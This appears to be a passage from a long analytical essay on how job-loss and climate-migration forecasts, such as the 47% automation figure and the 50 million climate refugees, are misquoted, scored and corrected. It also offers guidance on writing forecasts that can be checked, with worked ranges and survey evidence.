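People who want to debunk a number can also misreport it. In 2022 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, published *Oops* to show that Frey and Osborne's forecast had failed. *Oops* says they found that 47% of jobs "would likely be eliminated" over 20 years, and later puts "47 percent of jobs will be destroyed" in quotation marks. Frey and Osborne wrote neither phrase. The article also describes their scores as a government measure of how complex each job's tasks are. It leaves out the 70 hand-made labels, which are the weakest part of the method and would have been a better target for criticism.

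The misquotation made the critic's task easier. A claim that employers will destroy 47% of jobs looks absurd in a country that had added 16 million. Frey and Osborne claimed that machines could technically do 47% of jobs, which needs a different test, such as whether engineers have built machines that can. Coelli and Borland were more careful and reminded readers that the 2013 paper didn't forecast losses. But one paragraph earlier, they wrote that it had predicted many jobs were at high risk of "being lost in ten to 15 years".

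A reader checking a rebuttal should therefore trace its number as well. The BBC's article on Bryant opened by saying that, according to him, 200 million people might have to flee their country, which is easier to doubt than what Myers claimed.

### Motives, and the case for a rough number

De Haas thinks the climate totals stayed in use because they were useful to people with opposite aims. Campaigners on the left used them to present climate change as urgent, and those on the right used them to argue for stronger borders. He suspects they also helped researchers and international organizations raise money. Stephen Castles, a migration scholar at Oxford when the BBC first interviewed him, believed Myers wanted to scare the public and politicians into acting, which Castles called "a very laudable motive".

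Estimates of the number of jobs at risk have a similar mix of users. Consultancies sell advice on coping with automation, and an alarming percentage brings in clients. An AI company benefits if people believe its product can do half of all office work. Sanders's staff used their figure of 100 million jobs to argue for measures such as a shorter working week. Sceptics have interests too. ITIF, the think tank that published a sceptical article on Frey and Osborne, also published *All Automation Is Good Automation*.

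None of this shows that a particular number is wrong. OpenAI's researchers had a commercial reason to publish only their highest exposure figures, but they also published the lowest. Motive also explains less of the distortion than critics tend to assume. The people who changed "up to 200 million" to "about 200 million" and dropped "equivalent" from Goldman's sentence were writing summaries. A motive is a good reason to look up the original, but the original's contents matter more than the motive.

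Myers defended himself by saying it would be better to turn out "roughly right than precisely wrong". He had a point, because climate change does uproot people, and officials who wait for an exact figure may do nothing for decades. He added that it would be harder to show that there were no environmental refugees than to show that there were some, but that defends only the claim that they exist. When Barnes objected that nobody should state a number they can't prove, Myers replied that you can't prove smoking causes cancer either. That is a poor comparison, because researchers had compared smokers with non-smokers for decades and nobody had done anything similar for the 200 million.

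Whether a number is "roughly right" also depends on what people use it for. Either 200 million or 50 million is reason enough to take the problem seriously, but the difference matters for planning, and UNHCR was using Johnstone's six million a year for planning. He expected weather disasters to displace about half of these people, or three million. In the decade to 2022, storms, floods and similar hazards displaced an average of 21.9 million people a year within their own countries. The figures aren't directly comparable, because Johnstone meant only people uprooted by climate change and many of the 21.9 million soon went home. Still, an agency that had bought tents for three million would have run out early in the year, even though the total behind its plan was widely known to be too high.

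Attention can also go to the wrong remedy. Durand-Delacre and colleagues argue that fear of mass migration has done little to protect migrants and has given governments arguments for stricter border controls. They don't measure this effect, and some of those controls would surely have happened anyway. The 47% figure prompted calls in Australia for a universal basic income and for a guarantee that would share out a smaller number of jobs. Those policies might make sense if half of all jobs were about to vanish, but if most jobs change instead, workers are more likely to need training and protection against lower pay.

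## Testing a forecast against what happened, and correcting it

When a forecast's date arrives, people usually ask whether the number was right. They should also ask whether the forecaster picked the right places or jobs, and whether the wording was clear enough to check.

A forecast can get the total number of jobs right and still be wrong about which occupations will grow. In 2022 Michael Handel of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics looked at about two dozen occupations that writers on automation often describe as threatened, and compared the bureau's old projections for them with what happened. The bureau had projected 33.6 million jobs in these occupations in 2018, and there were 33.5 million. But it had expected the number of ticket agents to grow by 8%, and that number fell by 21%. It had expected the number of laborers who move freight and stock to fall by 1%, and that number grew by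 more than 27%. The projection would have served an official who needed only the total, but it would have misled a ticket agent deciding whether to retrain. It could be checked afterwards because the bureau had named the occupations and the year, and it publishes the counts.

### The map of 50 million refugees

Myers forecast 50 million environmental refugees by 2010, but no source of data could confirm the forecast. By 2010, its origin was also unclear. The UN University's statement of October 2005 mentioned "predictions" of 50 million without saying who had made them. *UN Embarrassed by Forecast on Climate Refugees* (Bojanowski, 2011), a Spiegel Online article, suggests that they may have come from Myers. In 2008 Srgjan Kerim, then president of the UN General Assembly, said that estimates for 2010 ran from 50 million to 200 million. The upper figure looks like Myers's total for the middle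 of the century, dated 40 years too early.

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) also had a map on its website showing the regions climate refugees would probably come from. Carbon Brief credits the map to the newspaper Le Monde diplomatique, and UNEP's director credited a Norwegian center that works with the agency. Both may be right, since a UNEP spokesman said the map was made for a newspaper.

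In April 2011 Gavin Atkins asked on the news site Asian Correspondent what had happened to the climate refugees. He compared the UNEP map with census figures and found that the places it marked as most at risk were "among the fastest growing regions in the world". Bloggers took up the story, and UNEP removed the map. According to BBC Radio 4, the old link led for a while to a joke about being lost with a faulty GPS.

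The agency's explanations varied. Its spokesman told Spiegel, "It is not a UNEP prediction," and said the map had misled some journalists into thinking it was. A spokesman told the BBC that UNEP had removed the map because it was wrong. In May the agency's executive director, Steiner (2011), wrote in the Guardian editorial *Climate migration will not wait for scientific certainty on global warming* that the map "over-simplifies the message" and that the science had moved on since 2005. IISD's (2011) summary of that editorial adds the spokesman's reason, that the media had wrongly attributed the findings to the UN.

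These explanations are compatible, but they call for different remedies. If journalists had mistaken the source, UNEP could have added a label, but if the number was wrong, readers needed an explanation of the error, and taking the page down did not do that. The BBC also pointed out that UNEP had funded the research behind the map, so "not a UNEP prediction" was true only in a narrow sense. The science had not moved on very much either, because scholars had been objecting to Myers's method since the 1990s.

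Steiner offered other figures in place of the forecast. He wrote that sudden disasters had displaced at least 36 million people in 2008, and that floods in India alone had displaced about 6.5 million. He conceded that science could not yet separate the effect of climate change from other causes, but argued that governments had restricted asbestos and leaded fuel before they had complete proof. That is a good argument for preparing early, but it doesn't depend on the forecast of 50 million or show that the forecast was right.

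### What a growing population can hide

Atkins had shown that the marked places were not emptying. Many readers concluded that nobody had been displaced, which doesn't follow.

Suppose a coastal district had 1,000,000 people in 2000 and would have had 1,200,000 in 2010 without floods. If floods drive out 80,000 people, the 2010 census will count 1,120,000, so the district will still have grown by 12%. If those 80,000 people move to the capital, the national total will not change. Myers had expected many of the refugees he predicted to stay in their own countries, so national census figures were a particularly poor test of his forecast.

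The increase was also small beside ordinary population growth. For the total to rise from 25 million to 50 million in 15 years, it had to grow by about 1.7 million people a year, while the world's population was growing by roughly 80 million a year.

A city's growth can even result from displacement. The UN University had named Sanaa, the capital of Yemen, as a city that people might have to leave because its groundwater could run out by 2010. Bojanowski reports that a UN news agency had moved that date to 2017, and that the city had grown by 585,000 people since 2004, to almost 2.3 million. There was clearly no exodus. But a head count can't show why people came, and some of Sanaa's new residents may have been the kind of people Myers had in mind, since farmers who lose their land often move to the nearest big city.

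Hannah Smith, who managed a refugee project at a British climate charity, told Carbon Brief in 2011 that the census data "does not allow us to say no one is moving".

The census figures do count against the stronger claim that whole regions would lose their people by 2010. Officials had already planned to relocate the people of Tuvalu, a Pacific island state, but its 10,000 inhabitants were still there. A map that marks danger zones invites that reading, so Atkins's challenge to it was fair.

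Bojanowski's article also contains a weaker argument. It cites survivors of the March 2011 earthquake and tsunami in Japan, many of whom were returning to rebuild, as apparent confirmation that people rarely emigrate after disasters. But what people in a rich country did in the month after an earthquake is poor evidence of how farmers in the Sahel respond to twenty years of failing soil.

### Why nobody could score the forecast

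Scoring the forecast would have required a count of environmental refugees in 2010 made the same way as the 1995 count. Researchers had not agreed on a figure or on a method for producing one. Myers described the 1995 assessment as the latest comprehensive one, and nobody had repeated it.

Repeating Myers's calculation might not have tested his forecast. He had estimated that China had 6 million environmental refugees by taking 5% of its 120 million internal migrants. If the number of internal migrants had doubled by 2010 because factories were hiring, the same 5% would have given 12 million, and China's part of the forecast would have come true whatever had happened to the land.

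Disaster figures can't show whether Myers's forecast was right. Natural hazards displaced 17 million people in 2009 and 42 million in 2010, according to the Foresight report from the UK Government Office for Science. A defender of Myers could cite the 2010 figure as close to his 50 million, and a critic could cite the 2009 figure. Both include people displaced by earthquakes and people who soon went home, and they leave out people who gradually gave up farming, who made up much of Myers's total.

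In 2011 Myers stood by the 50 million, telling the BBC that the number was "very cautious" and that he had interviewed governments, agencies and scientists in the countries concerned and visited refugee camps. Visits like these can show that environmental refugees exist and why particular families left, but they can't produce a world total unless the places visited fairly represent the world, and Myers didn't claim they did.

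His better-known defence, that it is better to be "roughly right than precisely wrong", is sensible if the forecaster states a margin of error. If Myers meant within a factor of two, any number from 25 million to 100 million would have confirmed his forecast for 2010. But 25 million was his figure for 1995, so his forecast that the total would double would have been "roughly right" even if it had not grown at all. A narrower margin would have made the forecast more definite, but testing it would have required someone to count the refugees. Myers said he would be "very suspicious" of anyone who asked where the refugees were, which anyone counting them would have to ask.

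In February 2011 Cristina Tirado, an environment researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, warned a scientific meeting of 50 million environmental refugees by 2020 and described this as a UN projection. Bojanowski reported her warning in the same article in which UNEP disowned the forecast of 50 million by 2010. The deadline had moved by ten years with the total unchanged, and no one had published an account of why the first forecast failed.

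### How institutions corrected themselves

The clearest official correction came in October 2011, six months after UNEP removed its map, when the Foresight report called the existing global estimates "methodologically unsound". Its main objection was that people migrate for several reasons at once, so nobody can attribute a share of migrants, actual or predicted, to the environment. About 740 million people were already migrants within their own countries at the start of the century, and environmental change affects the same wages, food prices and family ties that led them to move.

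This correction was more useful than UNEP's because it identified the faulty step. A reader who understood it could also reject later totals built the same way, whatever their size.

A year later the Government Office for Science reviewed what the correction had achieved. The UK energy and climate department credited the report with "improved and more realistic communication" of how climate change affects migration. The environment department used it in a national assessment of climate risks, UNHCR said it had influenced the agency's thinking, and UNEP used it as a reference for a regional study. These are mostly the organizations' own descriptions, collected by the office that had produced the report, so they are better evidence that officials read the report than that officials stopped quoting the old totals.

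In *Migration, Climate Change and the Environment* (2009), IOM instead published the whole range of forecasts for 2050, which "vary by a factor of 40", from 25 million people to one billion, and did not choose among them. That was more honest than repeating Myers's 200 million alone.

But IOM's policy brief is wrong to attribute the spread largely to which of the IPCC's climate scenarios comes true. The top of the range matches Christian Aid's forecast of a billion people displaced, most of them by dams and other development projects, so no change in emissions would turn 25 million into that figure.

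That December IOM published a longer report and was blunter in announcing it, calling the same figures "guesstimates" that only underlined how little serious research existed (IOM). Although IOM had declined to pick a number, the German broadcaster DW opened its article about the report, *Climate consequences* (2009), with the largest one, reporting that global warming could drive as many as a billion people from their homes.

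A range protects readers only if the low end is quoted along with the high end. IOM itself has since written that climate change could cause the internal migration of "up to 216 million" people by 2050 (IOM). This figure comes from the World Bank's Groundswell work and is much better founded than Myers's, but IOM gives only the top of the range.

### What happened to the jobs behind the 47%

Frey and Osborne estimated what machines could do, not how many jobs would be lost, so employment data can't show whether 47% was too high. But the data can test their ranking of occupations, because they wrote that readers could treat their probabilities as "a rough timeline", with high-scoring occupations likely to go "relatively soon". If so, employment in those occupations should have grown more slowly than elsewhere. Three groups of researchers have looked at the riskier jobs, though they didn't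 all use the same list.

| Source | Period | Jobs rated or described as threatened | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coelli and Borland, US | 2013–2018 | +7.4% | +10.9% in other occupations |
| OECD, 21 countries | 2012–2019 | +6% | +18% in the less risky half of occupations |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics, threatened mainly by newer AI and robots | 2008–2018 | +13.9% | +6.6% in all jobs |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics, already affected by older computing | 2008–2018 | +2.7% | +6.6% in all jobs |

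Coelli and Borland compared Frey and Osborne's probabilities with employment growth. Employment grew a little more slowly in the high-risk occupations, those above the 0.7 cut-off, than in the rest, but the gap was small enough to be chance. The result was clearer when they used the full range of probabilities. Growth was about 6.6 points lower for an occupation scored at 1 than for one scored at 0, so the ranking had some predictive value.

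Economists already had most of the information in Frey and Osborne's scores. Since 2003 they had sorted jobs by whether the work follows a set routine and whether it is mainly mental or manual. Routine office and sales jobs grew by about 1% over the five years, and the other groups by 11% to 12%. Frey and Osborne had rated 81% of the routine office and sales jobs as high risk, so their scores did well largely by picking out jobs that the older, simpler method would also have picked. Once Coelli and Borland allowed for the older categories, the scores no longer helped explain which occupations grew. One of the worst misses was personal care aides, who look after elderly and disabled people. Frey and Osborne had put them at high risk, but their number rose from 1.14 million to more than 2 million.

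The OECD's test gives a more favorable result, but for different scores. *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021) checked the OECD's own estimates, which put 14% of jobs at high risk. In the comparison of 6% with 18%, "high risk" means the riskier half of 38 broad occupations, a much larger group than that 14%. The OECD concluded that its scores had predicted employment growth well, and on average they had. Yet food preparation assistants, the riskiest occupation, had the second-fastest growth.

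The two findings are compatible. Both show slower growth in jobs with higher scores, but only Coelli and Borland checked whether the scores improved on an existing method. The OECD scores might also add little after controlling for routine work.

The OECD brief also shows how slow job growth can hurt fewer people than expected. Workers with little education were concentrated in the riskier jobs, but their employment rate kept pace with everyone else's, largely because there were fewer of them by 2019. If their numbers had held steady, the same slow growth could have left many of them without work.

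Handel began with the occupations that well-known books and papers use as examples. He separated jobs that only the newest AI and robots seemed likely to threaten, such as truck drivers, cleaners and interpreters, from jobs that older computing had already affected. The first group grew faster than the bureau had projected, but this is limited reassurance because fast-food workers and freight laborers accounted for about 86% of the increase. The number of interpreters grew by 49%, from a small base, while the number of landscaping workers didn't change.

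In the second group, the number of telemarketers fell by 51% and the number of computer programmers by 41%, while the bureau had projected falls of 11% and 3%. The alarmists were closer to the truth about programmers than the official projection was. But both occupations had already shrunk by about a third between 1999 and 2009, so Handel saw no sign that AI had started the decline. Some of the programmers' work had probably moved to other countries or to jobs with other titles.

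Handel also unfairly treated Frey and Osborne's 47% as a forecast that the number of jobs would fall by that much in 20 years, or roughly a quarter per decade. Occupations that shrank at least that fast from 1999 to 2018 held only 9% of jobs in 1999. That is a good answer to people who say that half of all jobs will vanish, but Frey and Osborne did not say that.

In 2020 Frey told the New Statesman that his study with Osborne was still "the most methodologically solid prediction out there". Two years earlier he and Osborne had written that it was not a prediction. He can reasonably hold both views if he means a prediction of what machines will be able to do, and he made that distinction again in the interview.

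This answers anyone who cites rising employment as proof that the 47% was wrong, but not Coelli and Borland, who accepted the distinction and asked only whether the scores helped to explain which occupations grew. Frey's complaint about the OECD is stronger. He argued that its researchers had never shown that differences between workers in the same occupation explain their much lower estimate, and Coelli and Borland also have doubts about that explanation.

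### A forecast that is not yet due

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push US unemployment to 10-20% within one to five years. The earliest of those dates, May 2026, has passed, and the latest is May 2030. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to *Human Resources Director*.

That figure doesn't refute Amodei's forecast, which has three and a half years left. Unemployment would have to rise another 6 points to reach 10%, the bottom of his range, which would put about 10 million more people out of work. Reaching 20% would put about 27 million more out of work. Goldman Sachs estimated a rise of around 2.4 points if companies adopt AI quickly and it displaces more labor than past technologies. The rise needed to reach 10% is two and a half times that.

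The path someone expected also matters. A steady climb from 4% to 10% over five years would have brought the rate to about 5.8% after 18 months, so anyone who expected that should lower their estimate now. Someone who expected several quiet years and then a sudden drop in hiring, perhaps in a recession, has learned less from the 4.0%.

So far, Amodei's forecast of which workers AI would affect has held up better than his forecast of how many. He said AI would hit junior office workers, and in the payroll records that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied, employment of the youngest workers fell in the most exposed jobs while it grew elsewhere. Whether AI caused this is still in dispute, and a fall of about 11% is far short of the half in his forecast.

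The unemployment part of the forecast will be easier to check than the part about entry-level jobs. The government publishes an unemployment rate every month, so in June 2030 anyone will be able to see whether it reached 10%. But no official series counts "entry-level white-collar jobs", so a critic and a defender could choose different definitions in 2030 and reach opposite conclusions, as people did with climate refugees in 2010.

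The word "could" also makes the forecast hard to test. If unemployment peaks at 7%, Amodei can fairly reply that he described a possibility. A warning is also partly an attempt to change what happens, so if a government acted on it and prevented mass unemployment, the forecast would look wrong. Myers's admirers could defend his forecast in the same way. This defence is convincing only if someone can point to what governments did and show that it made the difference.

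### When a failed number becomes proof of no problem

After the map came down, some critics went well beyond faulting Myers. The CounterVortex blog post *Still no 50 million climate refugees, skeptics gloat* complained that they were using the failed forecast to dismiss global warming itself as propaganda. It compared this with an error from the year before, when the IPCC accidentally reversed two digits in the year by which glaciers would disappear. In both cases a wrong number gave people a reason to reject the better evidence around it.

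A forecast can be wrong even when the problem it describes is real. If the right number for 2010 was 10 million, Myers's forecast was five times too high, and 10 million people still needed help. We can conclude from the missing refugees that his method was poor, but not whether the true figure was 10 million, 30 million or close to zero.

People can overcorrect about jobs in the same way, by taking growth in total employment as evidence that automation threatens nobody. US employment grew by 6.6% between 2008 and 2018, but telemarketers lost half their jobs. A low unemployment rate today can hide a similar loss among young office workers.

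Failed forecasts are a reason to doubt new ones, but mostly those made in the same way. If a new report counts every exposed job as lost, readers can discount it heavily, because that step has failed before. A forecast built from hiring records deserves its own test. The reassuring results for 2008 to 2019 are also limited evidence about the present, because they predate ChatGPT. They show that employers were slow to replace people with the machines of that decade, but programmers and translators now face systems that can do far more of their work.

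## Writing a job-loss forecast that can be checked

Nobody could score Myers's forecast of 50 million environmental refugees because he never said which count to check it against. A forecaster of AI job losses can avoid this problem by specifying seven things in writing.

1. Name the unit. Carbonaro (2026), in *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027*, gives 6.9 million unemployed Americans in November and an unemployment rate of 4.0%, which implies that about 166 million people had work. The number of payroll jobs is different, because a person with two jobs appears in it twice and the self-employed don't appear at all. The forecaster should also say whether she has subtracted new jobs.
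2. Name the population and the period. A prediction of "an AI layoff wave" with no deadline can slip every year. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, reported that Goldman Sachs considered the wave merely delayed.
3. Name the comparison, which may be today's employment or an estimate of employment without AI.
4. Publish every input with its source, and label the guesses as guesses.
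5. Give a range, say how likely the truth is to fall inside it, and name the input that widens it most. Myers wrote in 1993 that his 150 million might be a third too high, according to Fitch (2020), in *Predictions of mass-migration due to climate change are rife*. He didn't explain why a third, and the caveat disappeared as others quoted the number.
6. Name the data series, the release and the date that will settle the forecast. US payrolls fell by 6,000 in November, and the same report revised earlier months down. A change that small can switch sign at the next revision, so "payrolls will fall" needs to specify which release counts.
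7. Keep the old versions public beside the new ones, with dates and reasons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* is a good example. The institute, which surveys experts about AI, corrected both that post and the report behind it after a reader found an error involving the framing of a question.

### An illustrative calculation

This example uses invented inputs to show the method. A forecaster wants to estimate how many US jobs AI will eliminate by December 2030, without subtracting new jobs. Her comparison is an economy in which employers stop adopting AI in December 2026. She starts with 160 million jobs and uses three inputs.

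In this forecast, 15% to 50% of jobs are exposed to AI, roughly the range that different AI models produced with the same scoring rules. Employers adopt AI for 30% to 70% of the exposed work by the deadline, and jobs are lost in 5% to 25% of the work where they adopt it. This last input has the least evidence behind it. It accounts for both whether employers use AI to replace or assist workers and any new demand that saves jobs.

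Low: 160 million × 0.15 × 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.36 million

High: 160 million × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.25 = 14 million

The high figure is 39 times the low one, which is close to the 40-fold range IOM published for climate migration, but here a reader can see where the range comes from. With every input at its midpoint, the result is 3.9 million. The table shows how the result changes when one input moves and the other two stay at their midpoints.

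| Input that varies | Jobs lost at its low end (millions) | Jobs lost at its high end (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed share, 15–50% | 1.8 | 6.0 |
| Adoption, 30–70% | 2.3 | 5.5 |
| Adopted work that ends in a lost job, 5–25% | 1.3 | 6.5 |

Better data would help most on the last input, the share of adopted work that ends in a lost job. Knowing that this share is exactly 15% would shrink the range from 39-fold to about 8-fold, while knowing the exact rate of adoption would shrink it only to 17-fold. Yet researchers have put far more work into scoring exposure than into following what happens to jobs after an employer adopts AI.

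Computer scientists who model refugee movements gave similar advice in The Conversation: the less evidence modelers have for an assumption, the more they should vary it to see how the result changes. Their model correctly placed about 75% of refugees in several past conflicts, but they refused to call that forecasting because they already knew how the fighting had developed. A job-loss model that fits data from 2022 to 2026 has the same advantage, since its builder knows how interest rates changed.

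The extremes of 0.4 million and 14 million are less likely than they look, because each requires all three inputs to be at the same end of their ranges. If the inputs are unrelated and every value within each range is equally likely, the total has about an 80% chance of falling between 1.5 million and 7 million. The inputs probably are related, though, because a big improvement in AI would raise exposure, speed up adoption and let employers replace more people. An 80% range that accounts for this is somewhat wider, and the forecaster should publish it along with the assumption behind it.

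### Turning the range into questions with dates

No statistic will ever report the 3.9 million, so the forecaster has to say what her estimate implies for published data. Multiplying her last two inputs gives a loss of 1.5% to 17.5% of exposed jobs, with 7.5% at the midpoints. She could write three questions and attach a probability to each:

- Will US payroll employment in December 2030 be lower than in December 2026, using the figures for both months that the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes in February 2031? (45%)
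- Will employment in a list of exposed occupations, published today, fall by at least 7.5% relative to all other occupations between May 2026 and May 2030, in the bureau's annual occupational survey? (50%)
- Will more than half of US workers say in 2030 that they use AI every day at work, in a survey she names today? (50%)

A recession could make the answer to the payroll question yes even if AI had no effect, so that question is the weakest test of her theory, though it is the one most readers care about. The occupational question is a better test, provided that she fixes the list of occupations now. Even then, a worker who moves from an exposed job to another kind of job widens the gap twice, by shrinking one group and enlarging the other. The bureau also warns against using this survey to follow trends, partly because definitions of occupations change. Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting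 Hub*, a set of public forecasts on a prediction platform, handles those changes by converting any new categories back to those of 2025.

The question about daily use tests only the adoption input. On 5 December 2026, the median Metaculus forecast was that 52% of workers would use AI daily in 2030, up from 15% in May 2026, and the middle half of the forecast ran from 38% to 65%. That range is reasonably close to the illustrative 30–70%, but the check is loose because a clerk who asks a chatbot one question a day counts as a daily user even if AI does none of her exposed tasks.

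Probabilities make the answers easy to score. The Brier score, a common method, squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0, so lower is better. A forecaster who said 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Always answering 50% scores 0.25 every time, so a useful forecaster has to average less than that. Dozens of questions can establish a forecaster's skill. Three are too few for that, but they can still show which part of a forecast failed, for example if adoption reached 60% and the exposed occupations hardly shrank.

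### What economists expect, and how 10 million jobs came out of it

A forecaster who doesn't trust her inputs can publish scenarios, ask experts or crowdsource the forecast. Groundswell's scenarios range from 44 million to 216 million climate migrants and have no probabilities attached, so a newspaper can pick the highest one.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) fixed that by asking people both how likely each scenario was and what would happen in it. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and covered 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in industry or policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. It took eight hours on average. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant by 2030, and in the rapid one it surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks. Economists gave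 the rapid scenario an average probability of 14%, the moderate one 47% and the slow one 39%.

The main measure of work was the labor force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. It was 62.6% in January 2025. The table shows the median forecasts.

| Group | 2030, overall forecast | 2050, overall forecast | 2050, if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61.0% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
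| AI industry and policy experts | 61.1% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 62.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 62.0% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

The groups' medians are close together, but individual economists were very unsure. Each gave a low estimate, with a 10% chance that the true figure would be lower, and a high estimate, with a 10% chance that it would be higher. For 2050 under rapid progress, the median low estimate was 45.5% and the median high estimate was 61%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a summary of the same survey. That gap equals about 42 million of today's 270 million adults.

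The survey made news because Karger and colleagues wrote that AI would account for a loss of about 10 million jobs by 2050 under rapid progress. They explained in a footnote that they subtracted the 55.0% participation forecast under rapid progress from the 59.2% forecast under slow progress, multiplied the 4.2-point difference by 270 million adults to get about 11 million, and rounded down. Showing the calculation is good practice because anyone can redo it with another comparison. Replacing 59.2% with the Congressional Budget Office's 2050 forecast of about 62.2% gives 19 million. Comparing the slow forecast with the economists' overall forecast of 58.3% gives about 2.4 million, which is closer to the effect the economists expect AI to have.

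The 10 million are also people who have stopped working and looking for work, so they shouldn't be called "lost jobs." A person who loses a job and looks for another is still in the labor force and isn't counted here. Some of the 10 million may have retired early because AI made them richer.

The trade publication Human Resources Director then ran the headline "A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force", adding only "economists warn". The rapid scenario and its 14% probability appear further down the article, which credits the 14% to the median economist, although it was the average and the median was 10%. Even a carefully documented figure can lose its conditions in a single retelling, so a forecaster who expects coverage should put the condition in the same sentence as the number.

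Karger and colleagues also found that almost none of the variation in the economists' forecasts came from different views of how fast AI will improve. For participation in 2050, 57% came from each economist's own uncertainty within a given scenario, and 40% from disagreement about what AI of a given ability would do to work. Similarly, the input with the widest range in the worked example was what employers do after they adopt AI. This breakdown could be off because two economists who both accept "rapid progress" may picture different machines, which would make a disagreement about AI look like one about economics. Karger and colleagues think this effect is small.

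The sample is also a reason for some caution, because about 3% of the 4,866 experts the team contacted completed the survey. Only two of the economists came from the group of well-known economists that included Nobel laureates. The researchers weighted the economists' answers by experience and region to match everyone they had invited, but weighting can't correct for people who took part because they already had strong views on AI. The survey screen also showed past data prominently, which Karger and colleagues concede may have pulled the forecasts towards historical trends.

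### Surveys about AI itself

Questions about when AI will reach a given level are even easier to misquote. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists, superforecasters and the public. The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that does at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation better than 90% of professionals, at no more than five times the cost of human labor.

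The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expected year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median of 2047. By these figures, the experts' chance of AGI by 2050 is half of 80%, or 40%, so it would be wrong to write "Experts expect AGI by 2050".

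The same survey shows how quickly an AI forecast can go out of date. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. When the survey opened on 20 April, the limit was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR reported a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Forecasters of job losses should therefore give the date on which they judged what AI can do.

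Jumps in AI needn't all change the jobs forecast by the same amount. Another panel gave the rapid scenario higher odds in February 2026, but Karger and colleagues found the panel's economic forecasts much like those in their own survey.

Some survey questions are too vague to check against later data. In May 2026 the Clark Center at the University of Chicago asked leading US economists whether AI would bring a "substantial increase" in unemployment in advanced countries within ten years. Weighted by confidence, almost two-thirds were uncertain, a quarter disagreed and fewer than 10% agreed, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Even Economists Aren't Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market* (2026). The poll is good evidence that economists don't know. But one economist might call an increase from 4% to 5.5% substantial and another might not, so the unemployment figures in 2036 may not settle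 which side was right.

### Forecasting tournaments

Forecasting tournaments avoid vague wording because someone has to decide who won. The announcement of Metaculus's *Labor Automation Tournament* lists 93 questions on jobs, wages, AI use and education. Anyone can take part, and the platform combines the answers into a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. The table shows the crowd's forecasts, as of 5 December 2026, for US employment compared with 2025.

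| Year | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | -2.3% | 0% | +1.8% |
| 2030 | -6.2% | -0.9% | +3.2% |
| 2035 | -11.3% | -2.2% | +4.5% |
| 2035, if AI stops improving | -5.2% | +0.7% | +6.0% |

The last row is an attempt at a counterfactual. The two medians for 2035 differ by 2.9 points, or about 4.7 million jobs out of 160 million. That is roughly how many jobs the crowd expects further progress in AI to eliminate, but 61 people answered the main question and 48 the conditional one, so part of the gap may come from who took part. The conditional question also assumes that employers keep the AI they had in about 2026, so the gap leaves out that AI's effect on jobs. And if AI keeps improving, nobody can score the conditional forecasts, so people have less reason to work hard on them.

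Metaculus also makes revisions visible. *Introducing the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* reports first-round median forecasts that employment would fall about 3% by 2035, compared with growth of about 3% in the government's latest projections, and that unemployment among new graduates would reach 12%. By December 2026 the medians were slightly less pessimistic, at a 2.2% fall in employment and 10.5% unemployment among new graduates.

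Participants give reasons as well as numbers. One pointed out that the number of photographic process workers took five years to halve, from 2010 to 2015, even though digital cameras had already made most of the work obsolete. Anyone who expects an occupation to collapse within two years should explain why it would shrink faster than photographic processing did.

A good general record doesn't guarantee accuracy on these questions. Metaculus acknowledges that they run longer than its usual ones, and few forecasters anywhere have a record on ten-year questions about a technology that changes this fast. The tournament also has only a few dozen forecasters. It is still probably the best of the alternatives for a decision due next year, because its nearest questions will settle soon and show whether to trust its forecasts. A survey that records experts' reasoning is more useful for 2050, because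 forecasts that far ahead can't be scored before people have to act on them.

### Do people use a range when they get one?

A forecaster can do all this and still find that readers remember only the biggest number, as DW did with IOM's figure of a billion. Experiments suggest that stating uncertainty can improve decisions with little loss of trust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website, on topics that included global warming and immigration. Readers noticed the uncertainty, and the small drop in their trust in the number and its source came mostly when the uncertainty was given in words instead of figures. A forecaster should therefore write "1.5 to 7 million" rather than "around 4 million, though this is uncertain".

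An experiment with weather forecasts suggests that people can act sensibly on a range. Joslyn and LeClerc (2012), in *Uncertainty forecasts improve weather-related decisions and attenuate the effects of forecast error*, had participants play the manager of a road maintenance company who must decide whether to pay for salting before a cold night. Participants shown the uncertainty in the temperature forecast made better decisions and trusted the forecast more than those shown a single temperature. They also kept using the forecasts when the errors grew.

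Deciding when to salt roads is easier than planning for AI, because the manager makes the same decision repeatedly, sees the result the next morning and knows what each mistake costs. A labor minister planning for 2030 gets only one try. The road-salting experiments are good evidence for editors who fear that a range will confuse readers, but they can't show that a range of 0.4 to 14 million would help a minister.

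### Planning without a reliable forecast

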